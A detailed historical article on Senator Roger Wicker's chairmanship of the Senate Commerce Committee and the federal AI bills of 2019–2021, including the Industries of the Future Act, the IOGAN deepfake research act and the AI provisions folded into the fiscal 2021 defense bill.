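# Roger Wicker's Senate Commerce Committee chairmanship and early federal AI legislation, 2019–2021

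## Wicker, the Commerce Committee and federal AI policy in 2019

Roger Wicker, a Republican senator from Mississippi, chaired the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation from January 2019 to February 2021. During that time, Congress passed its first broad law on civilian research in artificial intelligence (AI), the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, as one division of the annual defense bill. Members of both parties and both chambers contributed to it. Wicker's contribution is harder to determine than his title suggests, because a committee chairman may write a bill, cosponsor a colleague's, schedule a vote on it, or only preside while others negotiate.

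### The chairmanship

Wicker succeeded John Thune of South Dakota, who had chaired the committee for the previous four years. Thune became Majority Whip, the second-ranking job among Senate Republicans, and could not keep both positions, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Congratulates Wicker on Being Named Chairman of the Commerce Commitee*. The committee's Republicans elected Wicker, and Transport Topics' *Sen. Roger Wicker to Lead Commerce Committee in 116th Congress* quotes him thanking his colleagues on January 9, 2019. The full Senate then had to adopt a resolution on committee memberships to make his chairmanship official.

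Wicker lost the chairmanship because Republicans lost the Senate. The 2020 elections and the Georgia runoffs of January 2021 left the chamber split 50–50, and Vice President Kamala Harris's tie-breaking vote gave Democrats control. The two parties did not approve a resolution dividing up the committees until February 3, the federal technology news site MeriTalk reported. Wicker remained chairman in the meantime, and a photograph in UPI's *Senate Commerce Science and Transportation Committee holds hearing on Raimondo nomination* (2021) shows him in that role on January 26. He handed over to Maria Cantwell, Democrat of Washington, on February 11, the date on the transcript of *Commerce Committee Gavel Transfer* (Cantwell, 2021), and took her former position as ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Congress had enacted the AI law on January 1, so its whole passage fell within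 his term as chairman.

The *Standing Rules of the Senate* list nineteen subjects for the Commerce Committee, among them the Coast Guard, marine fisheries, highway safety and sports. AI falls under two of them. The first is research and development policy in science, engineering and technology, which includes the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research, largely through grants to universities. The second is "Standards and measurement", which covers the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements, tests and mostly voluntary technical standards. A bill on AI laboratories at universities would therefore normally go to Wicker's committee, while a bill on AI at the Pentagon would normally go to the Armed Services Committee, which handles military research.

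AI was a small part of all this, and Wicker did not emphasize it at first. In *Wicker Begins Term as Chairman of Senate Commerce Committee*, Wicker (2019) introduced the job to his constituents by writing about rural broadband, Gulf fisheries, the Coast Guard and NASA's rocket-testing center in Mississippi. At his first meeting as chairman, he listed broadband, 5G, data privacy, aviation and many transport programs, and said the list was incomplete. AI does not appear in the excerpt in the Office of Sen. Roger Wicker's *Wicker Convenes First Committee Meeting of the 116th Congress*.

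A chairman decides which hearings to hold and has the largest say in who testifies. He sets the agenda for the meetings where the committee votes on bills, oversees the reports that explain those bills to the Senate, and usually speaks for the committee in talks with the House. Much of his power comes from leaving bills off the agenda, since a bill that never gets a committee vote usually fails without anyone having to oppose it in public.

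Each committee writes its own rules on when its chair may act alone and when the chair needs the ranking member's agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014), Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Other limits apply across the Senate. According to the service's *Senate Committee Rules in the 115th Congress*, committees must normally give a week's notice of a hearing, and any three members can ask the chair in writing for a special meeting, which the chair then has three days to schedule.

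### How a bill gets a vote, and how it gets money

Suppose a senator introduces a bill that tells the NSF to set up AI institutes at universities and allows $50 million a year for them. The bill goes to the Commerce Committee. If the chairman puts it on the agenda, members can amend it and vote on it at a meeting called a markup. The sponsor may offer a substitute, an amendment that replaces the whole text, often because weeks of private negotiation have made the original outdated. If the committee approves the bill, it is "ordered reported" to the full Senate, which may take it up or ignore it.

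If both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it, the NSF will have a new program but no new money. The bill is an authorization, which creates the program and may set a sum that Congress can later spend on it. The money comes from an appropriation, a separate law that the Appropriations Committees write, and they can provide the full $50 million, part of it or nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process* (2012) describes the authorized figure as guidance. It adds that an agency can generally spend appropriated money without an authorization, so an AI program may receive funds even if it has no law of its own.

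Getting to the president's desk is the harder part for a small bill. The Senate rarely gives small bills floor time. Most that pass do so by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and the House must then pass the same text before the two-year Congress ends. Shortly before Wicker took over the committee, for example, its Space Frontier Act, a bill on regulating commercial space activity, failed in the House on December 21, 2018. An incoming House chairman thought it neglected his own committee's interests, SpacePolicyOnline.com reported in *Wicker, Cantwell to Lead Senate Commerce Committee; Appropriations Leadership Remains the Same*.

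A sponsor can avoid the need for a separate vote by attaching a bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress had passed this annual defense bill every year since 1961, and members treat it as certain to pass again, so they try to attach unrelated measures to it. Our imaginary NSF bill could become a few pages among thousands in the NDAA, as the AI bills of 2019–2020 did. But its sponsor would have less control over it, because the leaders of the Armed Services committees manage the defense bill, and the text may change in negotiations that the Commerce chairman influences but does not run.

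### The hearing of December 2017

Before he led the full committee, Wicker chaired its subcommittee on communications, technology, innovation and the internet, where he held a hearing on machine learning on December 12, 2017. Machine learning systems pick up patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out. The transcript of the hearing is the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican, said at the hearing that his own subcommittee had held Congress's first AI hearing a little over a year earlier.

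In his opening statement, Wicker said excitement about AI was "deserved". He said machines that could sort through huge amounts of data would help people make better decisions in farming, health care and transportation, and would make businesses more productive and profitable. He then spent about as long on the risks. He wanted to understand how companies gather data, which data they feed to a system, how people program it, and how its users interpret the results. He warned that unrepresentative data could harm vulnerable groups or lead to unsafe, anticompetitive or biased decisions. He also raised privacy, cybersecurity, the effect on jobs and human control over the systems. These concerns were typical of the time, but he presented them mainly as threats to consumer trust, without which AI would not deliver its economic benefits. He asked the witnesses for "best practices" from industry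 and researchers.

One of the five witnesses was Cindy Bethel, a computer scientist at Mississippi State University, in Wicker's home state. She described robots that enter a building ahead of a police SWAT team and send back sound and video. Her university was also working on Therabot, a stuffed robotic dog for people in therapy, and on self-driving cargo vehicles, where the hard part is handing control back to a human who has stopped paying attention. Bethel thought the United States would stay ahead if the government kept "a light regulatory touch". When Wicker asked about federal money, she said that the NSF had funded Therabot and that her team had applied to it for funding for the police work. Such funding helps explain why AI research was his committee's business.

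Wicker's questions tended to be skeptical of regulation. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, had testified that AI needed no special regulations. Wicker asked whether anyone on the panel disagreed, and then asked Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, whether he agreed with Felten that regulation might impede AI. Felten did not correct this paraphrase, though his testimony had been milder. He wanted regulators to adapt existing rules, and he observed that new rules sometimes enable a technology, as aviation rules were doing for drones. Later Wicker asked which foreign "overreaches" the United States should avoid. Castro named a general right to an explanation of automated decisions and a right to opt out of them.

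His most pointed question about danger was whether a hostile power could let an AI system launch a cyberattack on its own. Dario Gil of IBM said that it was possible. Felten said that computer viruses already spread by themselves and that AI would make them more adaptive. Victoria Espinel, who led the software trade group BSA, objected that a person who sets a system to act automatically has still made the decision, only earlier. Cruz asked about machines with general, human-like intelligence, and both Felten and Gil advised the senators not to base policy on anything so distant.

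Other senators at the hearing were further along with legislation. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, found it hard to believe that there was "no AI policy at the Federal level" and announced a bill to create an independent commission. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Cantwell had drafted a bill to create a federal advisory committee. Wicker referred to these as his colleagues' bills.

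Wicker was more optimistic in his account for voters back home, *Wicker Chairs Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. He explained AI through traffic directions and spam filters, described the Mississippi State projects and cited 7,000 software jobs in the state. He reduced the long list of risks to a remark about making sure that people use the technology "safely and responsibly", leaving out bias and privacy. He did mention his own bill from earlier that year to promote computer science programs, but that was education policy, far from a federal program for AI.

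### The American AI Initiative

On February 11, 2019, a month into Wicker's chairmanship, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative. China and other countries had already pledged large investments in AI, according to O'brien's Associated Press report, *Trump calls for investment in artificial intelligence* (2019). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), consists mostly of instructions to agencies, many with deadlines.

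Agencies that funded research had to treat AI as a priority in their budgets and report each year which programs this covered and how much they expected to spend. All agencies had to look for data and models that outside researchers could use. Several departments and the NSF had to favor AI work when allocating time on their powerful computers. Agencies that ran fellowships and training programs had to consider AI a priority in those too. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, made up of senior officials, coordinated the effort.

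Two of the tasks concerned rules and standards. The White House budget office had 180 days to issue guidance on how regulators should approach AI. It was to work with the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and coordinates research across agencies. The guidance had to consider ways to reduce barriers to the use of AI while protecting civil liberties and privacy. NIST also had 180 days to produce a plan for federal work on technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems.

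The order provided no new money, and agencies were to carry it out only as far as their appropriations allowed. According to The Washington Times (2019), a White House official told reporters that the order would set no spending goal and that the administration would work closely with Wicker on AI. A day after the signing, the American Action Forum's *What’s in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) called the order an important first step and listed research spending and education funding among the big open questions.

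Wicker backed the order the day Trump signed it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Statement on President Trump’s Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*, he said that it would keep the United States a leader in emerging technologies, and that he looked forward to working with Trump on AI "fueled by American innovation, while protecting consumer data privacy and American values". The release also credited the order with "boosting investment", though the president can only ask agencies to request money, and Congress must provide it. It noted that Wicker's committee oversees the NSF and NIST, both central to the initiative. Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, responded the same day in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Sen. Warner on Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2019). He too spoke of AI's promise, but he wanted policymakers to think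 much harder about how people might misuse new technologies, a subject Wicker's statement did not address.

### What the law still lacked

Congress had by then legislated on military AI, in the defense bill for fiscal year 2019, but it had passed no comparable statute for civilian AI. The initiative rested on an executive order that the next president could withdraw, and the executive branch had also created the committee that coordinated it. Castro had complained in 2017 that the United States had no national AI strategy while Canada, Japan and China did. Felten pointed senators to a federal research plan from 2016, but agencies had written it for themselves, and no law required them to update or follow it.

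Congress had also not authorized a sum for a national program of civilian AI research. Felten had told Wicker's subcommittee that federal funding for AI research was roughly flat and that private companies were spending far more. Trump's order made AI a higher priority within existing budgets but did not direct the NSF to build new institutes. NIST had to write one plan about standards, but no law required it to keep developing them or to work out how to test whether an AI system was trustworthy. The order defined artificial intelligence, for its own purposes, as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which could help in adding up spending but could not tell an agency which systems a law covered.

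## The January 2020 hearing and the Industries of the Future Act

Wicker introduced S. 3191, the Industries of the Future Act, on January 14, 2020. It was the only technology bill covering AI that he led in this period. "Industries of the future" was the Trump administration's name for AI, quantum information science, advanced manufacturing, biotechnology and advanced wireless networks. Three other committee members joined him, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Committee Leaders Introduce Industries of the Future Bill*: Cory Gardner, a Colorado Republican, and Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, who led the science subcommittee, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. Wicker held a hearing on the same subject on January 15.

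### The hearing of January 15, 2020

All five witnesses worked for the federal government. The transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industries of the Future* (2023), lists Michael Kratsios, chief technology officer at OSTP; Walter Copan, director of NIST; France Córdova, director of the NSF; and Michael O'Rielly and Jessica Rosenworcel, members of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates commercial use of the airwaves.

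Wicker began his opening statement with AI, saying that American leadership in it was "critical to maintaining our economic and national security" and that the technology was changing how people treat illness, grow food and make goods. He also said the witnesses should discuss an unsolved problem, how to create global standards to ensure that AI systems are "reliable, safe, fair, and accurate". He said nothing else about the risks of AI in his opening statement, though he had said far more about them in 2017.

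Wicker's questions were about wireless networks and graphene. He asked the two FCC commissioners, Rosenworcel and O'Rielly, who was ahead in the "race" to build 5G networks and how soon the commission could auction mid-band spectrum, the radio frequencies that carry a lot of data over a useful distance. Rosenworcel said that at least 16 countries had held such auctions and that the United States was behind. O'Rielly thought it was too early to name a winner. In a second round, Wicker asked Copan about graphene, an extremely thin form of carbon. Congress had just given NIST $1.5 million to study it, and the University of Mississippi had a center for graphene research. He then asked Córdova to explain dynamic spectrum sharing, in which several users take turns on the same frequencies.

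Wicker asked no spoken questions about AI, leaving those to his colleagues. This is weak evidence that he was indifferent to AI, since he had said in his opening statement that it would depend on 5G, and senators were then arguing over who should get the billions of dollars from one of the auctions.

Cantwell raised the issue of deepfakes, realistic fake photos and videos made with AI. She feared that one could set off an international crisis before anyone showed it to be false. She also cited a University of Oxford estimate that automation threatened about 47 percent of American jobs. Copan answered that NIST was supplying standards, data and research on how attackers manipulate machine learning. Córdova said that the NSF was funding work on bias and misinformation, some of it jointly with Amazon. Kratsios said that lawmakers could not regulate well until researchers had found ways to detect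 fakes and biased algorithms. He also pointed to the AI principles that the United States and other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, had adopted in May 2019. All three had described work already under way, and Cantwell asked in reply whether the problem did not "take some leadership".

Cruz asked what the country had to do to keep its lead in AI, which the consulting firm McKinsey expected to add about $13 trillion to economic output by 2030. Copan wanted steady investment, wider access to research data and a strong American role in the bodies that write international standards. Córdova said that the NSF had spent $500 million on AI in the past year and planned to spend much more. Kratsios described the administration's strategy of research, training, regulation that left room for innovation, and work with allies.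 He said that adversaries were using AI to track and imprison people, and that the technology would reflect their values if the West fell behind.

NIST gave the clearest response to Wicker's point about standards later, in writing. By then it had published the standards plan that Trump's 2019 executive order required, and twelve of its experts sat on the main international committee for AI standards. Roy Blunt, a Missouri Republican, asked whether NIST would go on to develop a voluntary framework for trustworthy AI, like its cybersecurity framework. NIST replied that this "may be premature" because the cybersecurity framework had drawn on a mature field with many experts, while researchers were still working out how to measure whether an AI system was trustworthy. It said it would first hold workshops and build measurement tools.

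### What the bill required

As introduced by Wicker, the U.S. Senate's *Industries of the Future Act of 2020* (2020) gave the director of OSTP 120 days to send Congress a report. OSTP first had to work out how much the government was spending on civilian research in these industries, as a baseline. It then had to present a plan to double the AI and quantum part of that baseline by fiscal year 2022, and a detailed plan to raise spending on all the industries to $10 billion a year by fiscal year 2025. It also had to explain how federal money could attract private investment and propose any legislation the plans needed.

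The bill's other main provision was an Industries of the Future Coordination Council, which would advise OSTP for six years and then close. Its members would come from OSTP, the White House budget office and the existing interagency groups on AI, manufacturing and quantum science. At the hearing, Peters had used manufacturing to illustrate the coordination problem. When Congress's auditors tried in 2017 to add up federal spending on manufacturing, they found 58 programs in 11 agencies and could not produce a total.

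The bill neither provided nor authorized $10 billion. It set no sum for any agency, and Congress could have received the plans and ignored them. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost less than $500,000 over five years and expected it mostly to write OSTP's existing work into law. The Senate Commerce Committee's written report on the bill, *Industries of the Future Act of 2020* (2020), includes this estimate and states that the bill "would not create any new programs".

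New money for AI was coming through appropriations. In a written question after the hearing, Jerry Moran of Kansas, who chaired the appropriations subcommittee for NIST and the NSF, noted that Congress had added $8 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2020. The increase was small, but it was at least sixteen times the estimated five-year cost of Wicker's bill.

Descriptions of the bill often exaggerated what it would do. Eggerton's *'Future Tech' Funding Bill Introduced* reported that it would put "billions of funds" into the industries. The committee's press release, and Wicker at the hearing, correctly referred to plans but extended the doubling to all the industries, when the bill's text applied it only to AI and quantum science. In *Wicker Promotes Industries of the Future*, a column for his constituents later that month, Wicker dropped the word "plan" and wrote that the bill "would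 double the baseline investment in these programs by 2022", which it could not have done.

### The argument about China

Wicker based his case for the bill on competition with other countries. In the column he wrote that America had to take the lead on these technologies "before our rivals use them to build economic and military advantages", without naming the rivals. He argued that federal spending on early computers and military communications had led to the smartphone, so public research could prove useful far beyond its original purpose. He was also more optimistic about jobs than Cantwell, and expected the new technologies to "automate mundane tasks" and free workers for creative ones. Much of the rest of the column was about the shortage of workers who climb towers to install 5G equipment.

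The committee's report on the bill, which Wicker submitted to the Senate, compared Chinese and American research spending. Between 1991 and 2016, China's share of global research and development spending rose from 2.2 percent to 20 percent, while the American share fell from 37 percent to 25.1 percent. The National Science Board, which oversees the NSF, thought China might since have overtaken the United States in total spending. The committee added that federal research spending had fallen from $126.6 billion in 2010 to $121 billion in 2017.

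These figures show that China had become a major research power, but they are poor evidence about AI because they cover every field and combine government and business spending. A country's share can also fall while its spending grows, and the committee acknowledged that this was happening in the United States. China gained almost 18 percentage points and the United States lost about 12, so other countries' combined share must have shrunk too. If the trend was as serious as the committee thought, it was a reason to spend more on research, but the bill left that decision to a later Congress.

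At the hearing, Todd Young said that machine learning needs huge amounts of data and that China could simply take its citizens' private information. He asked how the United States could compete without giving up its privacy protections. Kratsios said that the White House budget office was asking researchers which federal data sets would be most useful to them. Agencies were also studying ways to analyze encrypted data without revealing the personal details in it.

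### From the committee vote to the defense bill

The committee approved the bill, with amendments, by voice vote on March 11, 2020, according to its *Committee Approves Industries of the Future Act, Five Other Bills*. A voice vote leaves no record of how each senator voted. At the meeting, Wicker thanked the Trump administration for its support, and several senators said the bill would help rural America, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee Passes the ‘Industries of the Future Act’*. Jim Baird, an Indiana Republican, had introduced a companion bill in the House two days earlier.

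The bill never got its own vote in the full Senate. By August the Senate had put an adapted version into its NDAA (Thomas, *FY21 NDAA*, 2020). The committee did not file its written report until November 17, eight months after its vote. The Senate placed the bill on its calendar that day and took no further action on it (LegiScan, *US SB3191*, 2020). The version in the NDAA became law on January 1, 2021, as section 9412, which is separate from the National AI Initiative Act in the same law.

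The enacted section, which the AGORA archive of AI laws reproduces as the *Industries of the Future Act of 2020*, kept most of Wicker's text, including the 120-day deadline, both spending plans and the six-year council. But Congress now required OSTP to define "industries of the future" itself, and it removed the White House budget office's guaranteed seat on the council, even though that office assembles the president's spending requests. Congress also asked the council for advice on putting research to practical use "while mitigating any risks", the section's only reference to risk.

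### What OSTP delivered

The report was due on May 1, 2021. By then Joe Biden was president and Wicker had lost the chairmanship. On May 5 the new administration sent OSTP's *Interim Progress Report on the Industries of the Future Act of 2020* (2021), which was addressed to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, not Commerce. In it, OSTP gave some figures for AI and quantum spending and promised the full plan within 90 days of the release of Biden's detailed budget for fiscal year 2022.

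The full report, OSTP (2022), is dated April 13, 2022, almost a year after the legal deadline. It expanded the industries of the future to thirteen areas, including batteries, clean technology and semiconductors. It gave these figures, in millions of dollars, for spending on AI and quantum science, excluding defense AI. The totals and percentages are calculated from them.

| Fiscal year | AI | Quantum | Both |
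|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, actual | 1,115 | 449 | 1,564 |
| 2020, actual | 1,437 | 672 | 2,109 |
| 2021, estimate | 1,539 | 793 | 2,332 |
| 2022, president's request | 1,670 | 877 | 2,547 |
| Change, 2019 to 2022 | +50% | +95% | +63% |

Doubling the 2019 baseline would have taken about $3.13 billion, so even the president's request fell almost $600 million short. Quantum spending nearly doubled, but AI spending, which was much larger, rose by only half. The 2022 request also fell short of doubling the interim report's lower baseline, the $1.41 billion that Trump proposed for fiscal year 2020, which it exceeded by about 81 percent. OSTP did not present a plan to close the gap and described the 63 percent increase as well above the norm for research.

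The $10 billion target is harder to judge because the total depends on what counts. OSTP added together all federal research on networking and information technology, quantum science and nanotechnology, and got $10.6 billion for the 2022 request. But by the same method, the total was already $11.3 billion in 2020, before the law existed. Pandemic funding raised the 2020 and 2021 figures, and OSTP acknowledged that it had counted some projects twice. It also thought the total was probably too low, because nobody kept a full inventory of biotechnology research. The target was therefore undemanding, since the government may have passed it before Congress set it. OSTP's figures stop at the 2022 request, so they don't show whether spending met the target in 2025. The law also required a detailed plan, but OSTP instead promised to work with Congress "year by year".

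OSTP did form the council, as a working group within the White House's existing system of science committees. Its members were officials who already led the groups on AI, quantum science, manufacturing and related fields, and they were to meet at least every three months. Their first job was to help write the late report. Under the law, the council must close on January 1, 2027.

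## The committee's AI bills and their route into the defense bill

Wicker's Industries of the Future Act called for plans from OSTP. Other senators proposed AI programs, some with large budgets, and his committee received five of their bills between May 2019 and June 2020. Congress passed only one of the five as a standalone bill. The ideas in the others could still become law through the NDAA, to which the House added its own AI bill in July 2020.

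### The Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act

On May 21, 2019, Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced S. 1558, the *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (U.S. Senate, 2019), with Schatz and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican. Trump had signed his executive order on AI three months earlier, and the bill would have given a similar effort a budget and a basis in law. It would have required OSTP to set up a coordination office and a committee of agencies, which would have a year to write a five-year plan. The NSF would appoint outside advisers, no more than half of them from the AI industry. Unlike Trump's order, the bill defined AI by what systems can do, such as learn from data or act without much human oversight.

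Most of the money would go to the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories: $300 million a year for five years, compared with $40 million for NIST. The NSF would fund up to five university centers at $20 million a year each, including one for AI in schools and one at an institution serving minority students. A House counterpart would give more to NIST ($90 million a year) and less to the Department of Energy ($225 million) and each NSF center ($10 million), according to the American Institute of Physics summary *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2019).

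Wicker's committee never voted on S. 1558. ProPublica's *S.1558* (2019) lists no action after the day Heinrich introduced the bill and the Senate referred it to the committee. Wicker may not have opposed the bill, since he cosponsored another with similar aims a year later.

Heinrich also drafted a Senate amendment, the *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*, to add his bill to the NDAA for fiscal year 2020 as a new title on AI. Congress created no such initiative in 2019, but supporters of a House bill succeeded with the same method in 2020.

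### The deepfake research bill

Congress passed only one of the bills separately, S. 2904, the IOGAN Act, by Nevada Democrat Catherine Cortez Masto and Moran. Its name comes from generative adversarial networks, a method of making deepfakes with two neural networks. One produces fake images or sounds, the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other.

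The *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020) requires the NSF to support research on detecting fakes, which may include work on watermarks for generated media and on how people react to manipulated content. It requires NIST to support research on the measurements and standards that detection tools need. It gave the two agencies a year to report to Congress on whether they could work with digital media companies on the problem. The law also covers other techniques for making fakes, in anticipation of new ones. It does not specify how much to spend on this work.

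Wicker had not sponsored the bill, but as chairman he put it to a committee vote. The committee approved it by voice vote on May 20, 2020, with a substitute from Moran, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Committee Approves Eight Bills, Seven Nominations*. Wicker filed the written report on November 9. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on November 18, and the House passed it without objection on December 8, according to LegiScan's *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020). Trump signed it on December 23, the day he vetoed the NDAA.

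### Three bills from the spring of 2020

In May 2020, Cantwell, Young and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced S. 3771, the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act. It revived Cantwell and Young's 2017 idea of a federal advisory committee on AI. The Commerce Department would bring together companies, researchers, labor unions, civil liberties groups and federal officials. They would have 18 months to send Congress recommendations on jobs, privacy, competitiveness, bias and police use of AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Bill Promoting Development and Understanding of Artificial Intelligence Passes Commerce Committee*, which also quotes Markey as saying that the country could not be "in the dark" about AI's effects on work and privacy.

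S. 3891, the Advancing Artificial Intelligence Research Act, was far more expensive. Gardner introduced it on June 4 with Peters and Wicker as cosponsors, and the committee later took up his substitute, the U.S. Senate's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2020* (2020). NIST would run a national research program, which could have several campuses around the country. The program would include at least one test bed where outsiders could check how trustworthy an AI system was. The NSF would set up at least six research institutes through competitive five-year grants, and one of them would have to share its computers with other researchers. The NSF would also fund graduate training and pilot a grant program for urgent research, both starting with AI.

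The table compares the sums in S. 1558 and S. 3891, in millions of dollars. It assumes the NSF would fund five centers under S. 1558 and six institutes under S. 3891, each at the full amount.

| Bill and agency | Per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1558, NIST | 40 | 200 |
| S. 1558, NSF centers | 100 | 500 |
| S. 1558, Department of Energy | 300 | 1,500 |
| **S. 1558, total** | **440** | **2,200** |
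| S. 3891, NIST | 250 | 1,250 |
| S. 3891, NSF institutes | 300 | 1,500 |
| **S. 3891, total** | **550** | **2,750** |

The $250 million a year for NIST was about thirty times the $8 million that Congress had added for the agency's AI work in fiscal year 2020. Only NIST's total of $1.25 billion was an authorization. The NSF figure is less certain. S. 3891 allowed the foundation to spend up to $50 million a year per institute, so the limit would rise with every institute beyond six, but the money had to come out of the NSF's general appropriation. Unless Congress increased that appropriation, spending more on AI would have left less for other fields.

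When the senators introduced S. 3891, Wicker said that AI could "transform society, the economy, and the government in dramatic ways", so it was important to understand "its benefits and challenges". He expected the bill to promote standards and keep the country ahead in research, according to Ripon Advance. His statement was general, and only Peters mentioned the rivalry with China, which Wicker had stressed in January. Wicker also thanked Gardner for his work on the issue, which fits the order of sponsors and suggests that Wicker was more a supporter of the bill than its author.

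Portman and Heinrich introduced S. 3890 on the same day as S. 3891. They were responding to the high cost of computing, which puts much AI research beyond the reach of universities. The U.S. Senate's *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* (2020) would have created a task force of twelve experts, four each from the government, universities and private organizations. The task force would have planned how to give researchers and students shared access to computing power and data, including who should own, secure and pay for the system. The bill would have funded this planning but not any computers.

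ProPublica's *S.3890* (2020) shows no action after the Senate sent the bill to Wicker's committee, but the final defense law still created the proposed task force. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, had introduced an identical bill in the House, and LegiScan's *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* (2020) lists her bill as related to the NDAA.

### The markup of July 22, 2020

Wicker put two AI bills, S. 3771 and S. 3891, on the agenda for July 22, 2020, but not S. 1558 or S. 3890, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2020). The agenda also included the FCC nomination of O'Rielly, one of the January witnesses, and bills on the Great Lakes, maternal health data, airports and sport fishing.

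The committee approved both bills by voice vote. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Committee Approves Eight Bills, Seven Nominations*, a release with the same title as the one from May, lists the amendments to each. Cantwell amended her bill, and Gardner's substitute replaced the text of S. 3891. The committee also added to S. 3891 a scholarship program from Peters and Gardner, meant to bring AI specialists into government. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body Congress created in 2018, had recommended the program.

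In a joint statement with Gardner and Peters, which Vote Smart reproduces, Wicker repeated most of what he had said in June and added that he was "eager to see our bill become law". The bill went no further. LegiScan's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2020* (2020) ends with the committee's vote, as does ProPublica's *S.3771* (2020), the record of Cantwell's bill. Neither bill got the written report or the Senate vote that the deepfake bill got in November.

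Business groups supported both bills. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, praised the advisory committee, the research money and the development of voluntary standards in a letter to Wicker and Cantwell the day before the markup (Quaadman, 2020, *200721 Artificial Intelligence Legislation Senate Commerce*). The software trade group BSA (2020) welcomed the prospect of NIST working with companies and others to develop a framework for managing AI risks. NIST had told Blunt after the January hearing that such a framework might be premature.

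The industry groups had reason to support the bills, since companies would gain research, trained workers and a say in the standards, and neither bill would impose rules on their products. The groups may well have believed, as BSA argued, that standards would build public trust, but their endorsements are not evidence that industry would have accepted binding rules.

### Algorithms in the SAFE DATA Act

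Wicker proposed some binding rules for algorithms in a consumer privacy bill, the SAFE DATA Act (S. 4626). He introduced it on September 17, 2020, with fellow Republicans Thune, Deb Fischer of Nebraska and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The committee's staff had circulated a draft in November 2019, and the sponsors later added protections against manipulation by online platforms' algorithms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker, Thune, Fischer, Blackburn Introduce Consumer Data Privacy Legislation*.

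One section of the text from the U.S. Congress covers platforms that use personal data to infer what each user should see. These platforms would have to tell users they do this and offer a version of the service without such inferences, with an icon for switching between the two. Thune had already proposed these requirements in a separate bill.

Wicker had warned in 2017 that AI could make biased decisions, but the section on bias was weaker and created no new ban on discrimination. If the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, learned that a company might have used data in a discriminatory way, it would have to pass the information to an agency that could act on it. The FTC would also have three years to study discrimination by algorithms, and would then write guidance for companies. Another section gave NIST six months to define "digital content forgery",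 which covers deepfakes and similar fakes, and a year to start a prize competition for ways to identify them.

A coalition of 20 civil society groups opposed the bill the following week, arguing that it would not protect consumers' privacy, according to New America's *OTI and Coalition Oppose the SAFE DATA Act* (2020). The committee scheduled a hearing on privacy legislation for September 23. But the last action BillTrack50 (2020) lists for the bill is its referral to the committee, so Wicker did not get a committee vote on his own bill.

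### The House bill enters the NDAA

The House had meanwhile moved faster on AI. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired its Science Committee, and Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the committee's senior Republican, introduced H.R. 6216 on March 12, 2020, a day after Wicker's committee approved the Industries of the Future Act. The AI division of the final defense law has the same name as this bill, the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020).

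Like S. 1558, H.R. 6216 directed the president to start a national AI initiative, with an office to run it and a committee of outside advisers, and like S. 3891, it provided for a group of AI research institutes. It also recommended funding levels for AI research programs, according to AIP's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*. Heinrich's bill was ten months older, but the overlap does not prove that Johnson and Lucas borrowed from it, since lawmakers often give new research programs an office, a plan and an advisory committee.

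Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, offered an amendment based on H.R. 6216 when the House Armed Services Committee marked up the NDAA. The committee accepted it, and the full House passed the defense bill on July 21, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Johnson Applauds Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence Initiative in NDAA* (2020). The House had already passed a broader AI bill inside the NDAA when Wicker's committee voted on S. 3771 and S. 3891 the next morning. Those votes probably still helped by giving the Senate's negotiators text that senators from both parties had approved.

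The House passed its defense bill by 295 to 125 and the Senate passed its own by 86 to 14. Members of both chambers then had to negotiate a single text in a conference. The Senate formally agreed to the conference on December 2, as Military Times (2020) reported, and the negotiators released a finished compromise the next day. They could finish that quickly only because they had done most of the work beforehand in private, which makes it difficult to tell who chose each AI provision. Wicker could influence the provisions both as chairman of the committee responsible for NIST and the NSF and as a member of the Senate Armed Services Committee.

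### Section 230, the veto and the override

In the last weeks of negotiation, the technology dispute was over Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites, including social media platforms, from lawsuits over what their users post. Trump threatened to veto the NDAA unless Congress repealed Section 230. He also objected to renaming military bases that honored Confederate leaders.

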